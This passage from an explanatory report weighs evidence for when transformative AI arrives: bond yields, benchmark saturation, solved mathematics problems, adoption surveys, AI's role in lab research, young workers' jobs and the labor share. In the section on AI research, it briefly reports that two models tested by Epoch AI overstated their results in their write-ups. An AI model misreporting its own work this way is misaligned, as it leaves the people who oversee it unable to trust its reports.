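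| Probability that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors put very little probability on transformative AI within ten years. By May 2026 the rate had risen to 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. If AI were the only cause, the increase would match the second row of the table.

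### Other causes, and the effect of uncertainty

There is little reason to think AI caused the rise. The same rate had risen by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. They expect the effect of transformative AI to be large enough to outweigh such causes, which is persuasive for a 13-point rise but not for a one-point rise.

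Using growth forecasts and interest rates from many countries, Chow and colleagues found that when forecasters raise expected long-run growth by one percentage point, long-term real rates rise by about half a point on average. This supports the theory, but the data are noisy, with changes in expected growth explaining at most a tenth of the variation in changes in rates.

Uncertainty can also cancel the signal. In the example above, a 5% chance of 30% growth next year, with 1% growth otherwise, raises the interest rate from 2% to 3.2%. If there is also a 5% chance that AI causes an economic collapse and consumption falls 20%, expected growth is still higher than without AI, but the interest rate drops to 1.8% because people save more in case of a collapse. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They add that rates might not respond to expected abundance if people care only about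 how much they have relative to others, or if new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. Wachter and Wachter calculate the interest rate in an AI-dominated economy with a 4% chance each year of a boom that nearly doubles consumption.

| Risk aversion | Real rate without AI | Real rate with AI | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
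| 1 | 3.90% | 5.85% | 1.95 points |
| 3 | 3.63% | 4.16% | 0.53 points |
| 6 | 3.10% | 3.18% | 0.08 points |

The more people dislike risk, the more they value a bond that pays out even if the boom never comes. Wachter and Wachter think these figures understate the full effect. Still, interest rates can be modest even when people are quite optimistic about AI, so low rates are weaker evidence against transformative AI than the 31% example suggests.

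### Who prices the bonds

The simple version of the argument treats everyone as one household. But if only a small group expects to get rich from AI, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth could hardly happen without benefiting most people.

Bond market evidence has since made this objection harder to dismiss. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas they should rise if good news about AI raises expected growth. The drop was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website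 Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result held in comparisons with other dates and after removing any one, two or three releases.

In the standard model, the average release would mean that investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Thirty permanent cuts of this size would lower the growth forecast by about 1.5 points, and it is hard to believe that investors watching AI improve would become that much more pessimistic about growth.

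Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth toward people who own shares, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to be worse off and save more. The people who gain may also save heavily, which would add to demand for bonds. Or faster growth may make government debt safer, an explanation that *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also explores. Wachter and Wachter estimate that an extra two percentage points of growth would reduce American government debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, enough to offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise in yields. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which explanation is right.

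There is a good reply for the most extreme case, in which machines can build more machines without human labor. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that the interest rate must then equal the return on owning the machines. Nobody would lend at 3% if robots reliably returned 30%, however much they wanted to save. Investors who were sure that full automation would arrive in ten years would demand a high yield on a 30-year bond today. In Maresca's (2025) model, households compete to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives, and rates could rise well before any breakthrough. But neither argument shows much about investors who merely think that full automation is possible.

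Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), gives some evidence that ownership matters. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize it, yields fall around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves, and rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This pattern would be expected if bond buyers thought that closed models would mainly enrich shareholders and open ones would spread the gains. If so, the same expected advance in AI could push interest rates up or down depending on who owned it.

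## Benchmark scores and solved problems as evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers and outside researchers test AI systems. Scores are available within days or weeks of a model's completion, long before any effect could appear in productivity statistics, so they are the most direct evidence for the capability date. But most benchmarks have a maximum score, and leading models now tend to reach it within a year or two. The timing depends on the test as well as on the models.

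### Why a saturation date depends on the test

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, reached this point in September 2026. Some of the problems would take a specialist several days. When the test appeared in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98% and calls the test saturated.

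Scores tend to follow an S-curve as ability rises, because a test is at first too hard to register progress and later too easy. The simplest formula for this is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*D* − *C*))

where *C* is the system's ability and *D* is the test's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Turning the formula around gives the log-odds of a score, which measure how far ability lies above or below the difficulty:

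*C* − *D* = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised test has 43 problems, and scores normally cover the 41 that are not public. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 right answers out of 41. The rise from 5% to 97.6% took the log-odds from −2.94 to 3.69, a gain of 6.63 in 14 months, or about 0.47 a month.

If ability had risen at that pace throughout, scores on Tier 4 and on an imaginary test three units easier would have been as follows.

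| Month | Tier 4 | Test three units easier |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | 51% |
| October 2025 | 18% | 81% |
| January 2026 | 47% | 95% |
| April 2026 | 79% | 99% |
| July 2026 | 94% | over 99% |
| September 2026 | 98% | over 99% |

The same AI systems would have reached 97.6% on the easier test about six months sooner. The shape of the curve is also misleading. Ability rises steadily in this example, but the Tier 4 score climbs 61 points between October and April and only 4 in the last two months, which would look like a breakthrough followed by stagnation on a chart.

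The actual scores did not follow this path. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the record at 38% around March 2026, whereas a constant pace would have produced about 70%. Most of the gain therefore came in the last six months.

Some of that late jump may come from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. If the old answer key was wrong on all 19, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% before the revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction, in January 2026, that also affected past scores.

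Log-odds are also unstable near the ceiling. One more mistake would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's log-odds to 2.97, a difference of a month and a half at the average pace. A perfect score would have made them infinite.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, along with their solutions. There is little sign that this access raised its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

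The same model can saturate one test and score close to zero on another. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The test is hard partly because systems must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI mentions an 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. High scores on this test will become harder to interpret as people publish solutions that later models can find.

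Whether a test counts as saturated can depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system works out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's announcement uses the higher score.

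### Putting many tests on one scale

One way around the ceiling is to combine tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues, whose *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also produced the sixfold estimate of yearly software progress, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula adds a steepness, *α*, for each benchmark:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

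A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce all the scores. We can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. GPT-4 has an estimated ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

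On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The difficulty of the newest tests is hard to estimate because few models have done well on them. A single number also doesn't show specialization. For example, Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall ability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 154, with an uncertainty range of 152 to 158.

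### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR measures ability in hours of human work. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and *β* at 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

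METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to the website Globaia, the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. That figure is doubtful, because METR has warned on its page since May 8 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. When a model completes almost every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time depends on a handful of tasks or is longer than any in the set. The time horizon therefore has a ceiling too, but a model near it gets a more uncertain estimate instead of a score of 100%.

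### Dating the speed-up of 2024

Both kinds of measure suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but the date and size of the change depend on the method.

| Series and analysis | Date of change | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' scale | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI's index, line with one bend | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's index, reasoning models against others | September 2024 | 2.3 |
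| METR's horizon, Epoch AI's estimate | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| METR's horizon, METR's doubling times | 2024 | 1.75 |
| METR's horizon, *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 | 2.1 |

The first two rows use the same method and much of the same data, so they hardly count as separate evidence. In the second, Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. For the third row, Epoch AI split the same index by type of model instead. It found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for other models.

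The last three rows all describe METR's time horizon. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration. Ho and colleagues report that METR's researchers saw the doubling time fall from seven months to four. *METR Time Horizons* uses METR's updated tasks and estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The April date is odd because the most likely cause of the acceleration, OpenAI's first reasoning models, came out only in September. The method may explain the gap, because it fits a line that can change slope but cannot jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump as well as a faster trend, so the line would have to steepen before September to reach the higher scores. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of only 3.3 points in September is enough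 to make the two trend lines cross in April.

The older scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's uncertainty range on the index runs from 115 to 133, which is more than a year's progress at either pace. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' test for acceleration usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of the simulations with no acceleration. The change it found in the real data was just under the twofold increase they had set as their threshold.

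Epoch AI's later analysis is more convincing. Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each of four series, then checked how well each curve predicted the rest. The straight line, which assumes a constant pace, did poorly on three series: the general index, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. It did best on the fourth, WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. But WeirdML included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change in pace there.

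The three series that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. They are good evidence that AI began improving faster at checkable work during 2024, but they do not establish the month and are much weaker evidence about other work. Progress may also have accelerated again later. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, estimated that progress there had about doubled.

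### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Open mathematics problems give a simpler measure, because anyone can count the ones that people or machines have solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks them by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most famous recent result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic completed in November with the company's internal Claude models.

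A Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed period, shows how surprising this is. If the expected number is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* events is

*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* ÷ *k*!

If every earlier year had matched the record of four, which is a generous assumption, the expected number in six months would be 2, and the chance of 32 or more would be about 2 × 10^−27. Even six or more would have been surprising, with a chance of 1.7%. The chance of 32 or more in at least one of the 68 half-years from 1992 to 2025 is still only about 10^−25.

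One window is enough to detect the change because it is much larger than the usual variation. A Poisson count with an average of 2 has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a count of 32 is about 21 standard deviations above average. By contrast, if quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, a one-point rise is only a third of a standard deviation in any one quarter.

The main flaw in the calculation is that AI results are not independent, because one new model can solve many problems at once. But even if solutions had always come in batches of eight, with 0.25 batches expected in six months, the chance of four or more batches would be only about 1 in 7,500.

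The number of solved problems depends on how many people try as well as on ability. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and posted results on 372 of them in October 2026. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. No community of mathematicians could have made a comparable effort in so little time. The jump in the number of solved problems therefore partly reflects when OpenAI decided to run and publish the experiment, and the ability behind it must have existed somewhat earlier.

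The total also depends on the choice of list. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by language models, and Leech and colleagues count 90 of its 500 problems among OpenAI's results. The definition of "solved" affects the total too. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open but with special cases solved.

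Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight.

None of these choices could plausibly make the break disappear. It is the clearest break in any measure of AI ability, though it covers only mathematics, and it came about two years after the indices sped up. But if AI keeps solving 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 will run out in just over a year, and the number solved in each period will then fall however capable AI has become.

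### Bundles of tests as definitions

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper adapts tests designed for people to measure ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

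That is a gain of 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029, but this projection is unreliable because the abilities improve at different speeds. Hendrycks and colleagues found current systems strong on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90% but would not match an educated adult. The date of a full score therefore depends on the ability that improves most slowly.

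The scoring also gives no credit for ability far beyond the human level. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in mathematics than one that matched an educated adult. Such an AI might transform science without meeting the definition. The ten separate scores are more useful than their total for dating a transition.

Whether current AI counts as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones used several definitions to assess the claim that it already qualifies because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labor.

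Forecasting questions need stricter wording because someone has to decide who was right. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* asks for the highest accuracy reported by the end of 2026. Any AI system counts if it works within realistic limits and has no unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. If Epoch AI revises the test, the new version applies as long as it is of "comparable difficulty".

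The June revision made that clause important. In May, traders thought a score between 60% and 70% was most likely and gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance. Errors in the old test might have kept scores near 62%, so some traders could have been right about that version. Clear criteria make it possible to score a forecast, but even with them, a high benchmark score does not show that AI has become transformative.

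### From ability to effects

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, who work more slowly than an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite standards. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

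AI's ability in mathematics can far exceed its practical effect. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He does expect some of the new ideas to have practical value once mathematicians or AI systems have understood and applied them.

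## Adoption, jobs and the labor share as evidence

AI affects the economy only once people use it. Wide use should change whom firms hire and, eventually, how much of their output goes to workers. AI use is easy to document, but economists dispute its effect on jobs, and the labor share was falling long before ChatGPT.

### What counts as using AI

The main current figures come from three surveys. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and Fortune reported the latest results in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup asked employees whether they use AI in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). McKinsey asked companies whether AI had affected their operating profit in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

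| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| US businesses that use AI | about 25% |
| Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% |

If we date the onset to when half of employees use AI at work, it has already passed by the measure in the first row but is still far off by the measure in the second. McKinsey's figure did not rise over the past year, so wider use has not yet led more companies to report a financial effect.

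A larger share of companies report an effect on profit from AI in McKinsey's survey than use AI at all in the Census Bureau's, so the two surveys must reach different companies or count different things. Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Korinek and colleagues report that 18% of firms in the Census survey used it in late 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. A survey that reaches mainly large companies will therefore find much more use.

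The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares several surveys of individuals, and some recent ones show AI use at work falling back.

### The one-percent rule applied to AI

Under Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule, the AI era begins when AI reaches 1% diffusion in the median sector. If diffusion means the share of firms that use AI, the median sector almost certainly passed 1% well before late 2025. But Jovanovic and Rousseau measured electricity's diffusion as a share of horsepower, which is not comparable with a share of firms.

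Suppose 100 factories have 1,000 horsepower each, and 25 of them install a single 10-horsepower electric motor. A quarter of the factories now use electricity, but motors supply only 250 of the 100,000 horsepower, or 0.25%. Electric motors had that share of horsepower in American manufacturing in 1889. A firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot is much like one of those 25 factories.

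The share of the capital stock, which Jovanovic and Rousseau used to measure the adoption of computers, would not work well for AI. Most firms rent AI from a few technology companies, so the chips count as those companies' capital and not as capital of the sector that uses them.

A share of tasks is closer to a share of horsepower. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it on about 10% of the occasions when they performed those tasks. Multiplying the two gives

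0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4%

of the economy's work. Running their scenarios for later growth backward from that point, AI would have reached 1% between about mid-2025 and spring 2026.

This date is sensitive to its assumptions. The 10% is a judgment, reached by lowering the Census figures because firms that use AI do so for few tasks and only some of the time. At 7%, AI would still be just short of the 1% threshold. The 1.4% is also an average for the economy, whereas the rule requires the median sector. AI affects 22% of tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 1% elsewhere, so a sector would pass 1% only if cognitive occupations did at least 43% of its work. These occupations account for 62% of American workers, so the median sector may well have passed, but not by much.

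Even a firmly established date would mark only the start of diffusion, and in both earlier cases the productivity gains came about 25 years after that.

### AI's share of AI research

AI companies report much deeper use in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

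To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how employees carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, which counts as "led" by AI, the system does most of the task from a general instruction and a person supervises. No category reached level 5.

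The jump from 1% to 26% in six months probably exaggerates how fast AI's role changed. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaboration" level or higher, so over 64% was at the level just below "led". When so much work is close to the threshold, a modest improvement can move a large part of it into the "led" category. For the same reason, the figure could soon jump again.

Another concern is that Claude was rating Claude. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures. One outside assessment already exists, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the source of the estimate mentioned earlier that progress there had about doubled. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and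 METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A 26% share and a doubled pace are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The rest of the speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead but do faster with AI's help.

OpenAI similarly tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter in its own research, which reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent and more computing power. More computing power would let researchers run more experiments even without better AI, so the record is weak evidence of automation.

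AI systems have done less well on tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

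These tests are consistent with Anthropic's index, because most research work is not invention and AI could lead a quarter of it while contributing few original ideas. Epoch AI, whose rating scale both companies use, has listed more than sixty kinds of task in AI research, and most of a researcher's week can go to tasks such as writing code and preparing data. But as AI takes over the easier tasks, the harder ones take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. Even if agents learn to do the harder tasks, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world data could still slow progress.

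The share of AI research done by AI is an early sign of faster improvement in capability. But it covers only a handful of companies, and it could reach 100% while the rest of the economy looks much the same.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, a company that processes pay for about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment trends by age.

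They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

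below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs to AI. If each kind of occupation would have had 100 young workers, but ten people take a less exposed job instead of an exposed one, the totals become 90 and 110, an 18% shortfall even though everyone is employed. Such shifts may explain part of the actual gap, since growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell only 1.9%, though employment in every older age group grew over the same period.

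Three details support a connection with AI. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, as one might expect if employers needed fewer beginners. The decline is also largest where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic publishes data on whether users delegate a task to Claude or work on it with Claude. For each additional standard deviation of delegation in an occupation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 10%, while collaborative use showed no such pattern. Finally, the effect of delegation shrinks steadily with age, which would make sense if AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from experience.

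Base pay has hardly changed with exposure to AI. Employers may be slow to change wages, and the records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are most exposed.

### When the gap opened

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measure changes from November 2022, but nothing in the data distinguishes that month. In a smaller set of firms with data back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, peaked in mid-2020, and then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed a pandemic boom and returned the two groups to roughly their 2018–2019 relative position by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterward.

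Several onset dates are therefore possible:

| Sign of a change | Date |
|---|---|
| Exposed jobs begin to lose ground | Mid-2020 |
| Exposed jobs fall below their earlier relative position | After November 2022 |
| Employment in exposed jobs is lower than a year before | October 2023 |
| The decline is statistically significant with the fullest controls | 2024 |

The third date comes from Richardson's count, in *Canaries Dashboard*, of 34 straight months of year-over-year decline through July 2026. Each figure compares a month with the same month a year earlier, so the decline could have started at any time in the year before the first of those months. The last date comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which attributes the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. This date is the best supported of the four, though it may be later than the true start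 because a small effect takes time to become significant.

The gap has kept growing, but it has not accelerated. It reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and 19% in June 2026, after another 11, so it grew by about 5.6 points a year at first and 4.4 points a year since. The dashboard's October 2026 update also suggests a slowdown. Since November 2022, employment growth for young men has been 5.2 points a year lower in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, but in the past year the difference was 4.2 points. For young women, it shrank from 5.8 points to 1.8. The least exposed group is small, so one year's figures are noisy. Even so, AI progress sped up in 2024 by most measures, and the payroll data show no matching speed-up.

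### Rival explanations

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Fortune (2026) lists higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, and remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested several of these by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap between most and least exposed jobs, ages 22–25 |
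|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation for the gap. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of this sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Excessive hiring in technology does not explain it either, because the gap is almost as large without technology firms or computer occupations.

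Remote work is harder to rule out. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that exposure to remote work could account for the fall in junior hiring. But the payroll study found a similar gap in occupations that people cannot do from home. The two teams probably disagree because their data differ, and neither claims to have measured what AI caused.

Controlling for education narrows the gap most, cutting it in half. In a second sample of firms, it narrows the gap from 19 points to a statistically insignificant 6. Graduates may be doing worse for reasons other than AI, such as lost schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can hardly separate these explanations, because none of the least exposed occupations has more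 than 35% graduates. With all three controls, the estimate's 95% range runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and the study leaves out firms that opened or closed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference between the two sources mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revisions of the survey's population weights, but this doesn't establish which source is right.

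Evidence from firms is mixed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, one American study found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged employees to use AI. If AI were the cause, the pattern should usually be stronger at firms that use it more. But a firm might also hire fewer beginners because it anticipates AI or because its competitors have adopted it, so the Danish result weakens the case that AI is the cause but does not rule it out.

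The payroll data suggest, at most, a possible onset in 2024 for one small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. If the whole 21-point difference in growth were a loss caused by AI, the loss would be about 0.9% of employment.

### How the labor share is measured

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose 0.7% over the year, less than a third as fast as output per hour.

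The level of the labor share depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and no record separates them. Suppose an economy produces $1,000. Employees earn $500 for 20 hours of work, and self-employed people earn $100 for 3 hours.

- If all the self-employed income counts as pay, the labor share is 60%.
- If none of it does, the share is 50%.
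- If each hour of self-employed work counts at the employees' average of $25, the share is 57.5%.

The usual American method estimates the pay of the self-employed from employees' average pay. This can create false movements in the labor share, because a rise in employees' average pay raises the estimate whether or not the self-employed earn more.

Corporate data avoid this problem because corporations' owners are shareholders, not self-employed workers. At nonfinancial corporations, labor costs per unit of output fell 0.8% in the year to the third quarter, while profits per unit rose 18.7%. The labor share probably fell there too, so the treatment of the self-employed is unlikely to explain the recent decline. But one year of high profits can have many causes besides AI.

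Depreciation matters because some output only replaces worn-out equipment, so nobody can take it home as income. In an economy with output of $100, pay of $60 and depreciation of $15, workers receive 60% of gross output but 71% of output net of depreciation (60 ÷ 85). If pay then falls to $58 and depreciation rises to $18, the gross share drops two points while the net share stays at 71%. AI could easily have this effect because chips lose value much faster than buildings. The official series uses gross output, so heavy spending on data centers could lower the reported labor share without shifting net income from workers to owners.

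### A record low on a falling trend

The labor share started falling decades before anyone used generative AI. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that it fell slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, or about 0.1 points a year. A series with a downward trend sets new lows from time to time even if the trend stays the same. Dating the onset of transformative AI to the start of the decline would put it around 1980, and a record low in 2026 does not by itself support a later date. The Stanford lab nevertheless classes the matching long rise in capital's share as strong evidence of transformation in its tracker.

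The useful question is whether the decline has sped up. One way to test this is to fit a trend that can bend at a date *T*:

labor share = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × (years since *T*)

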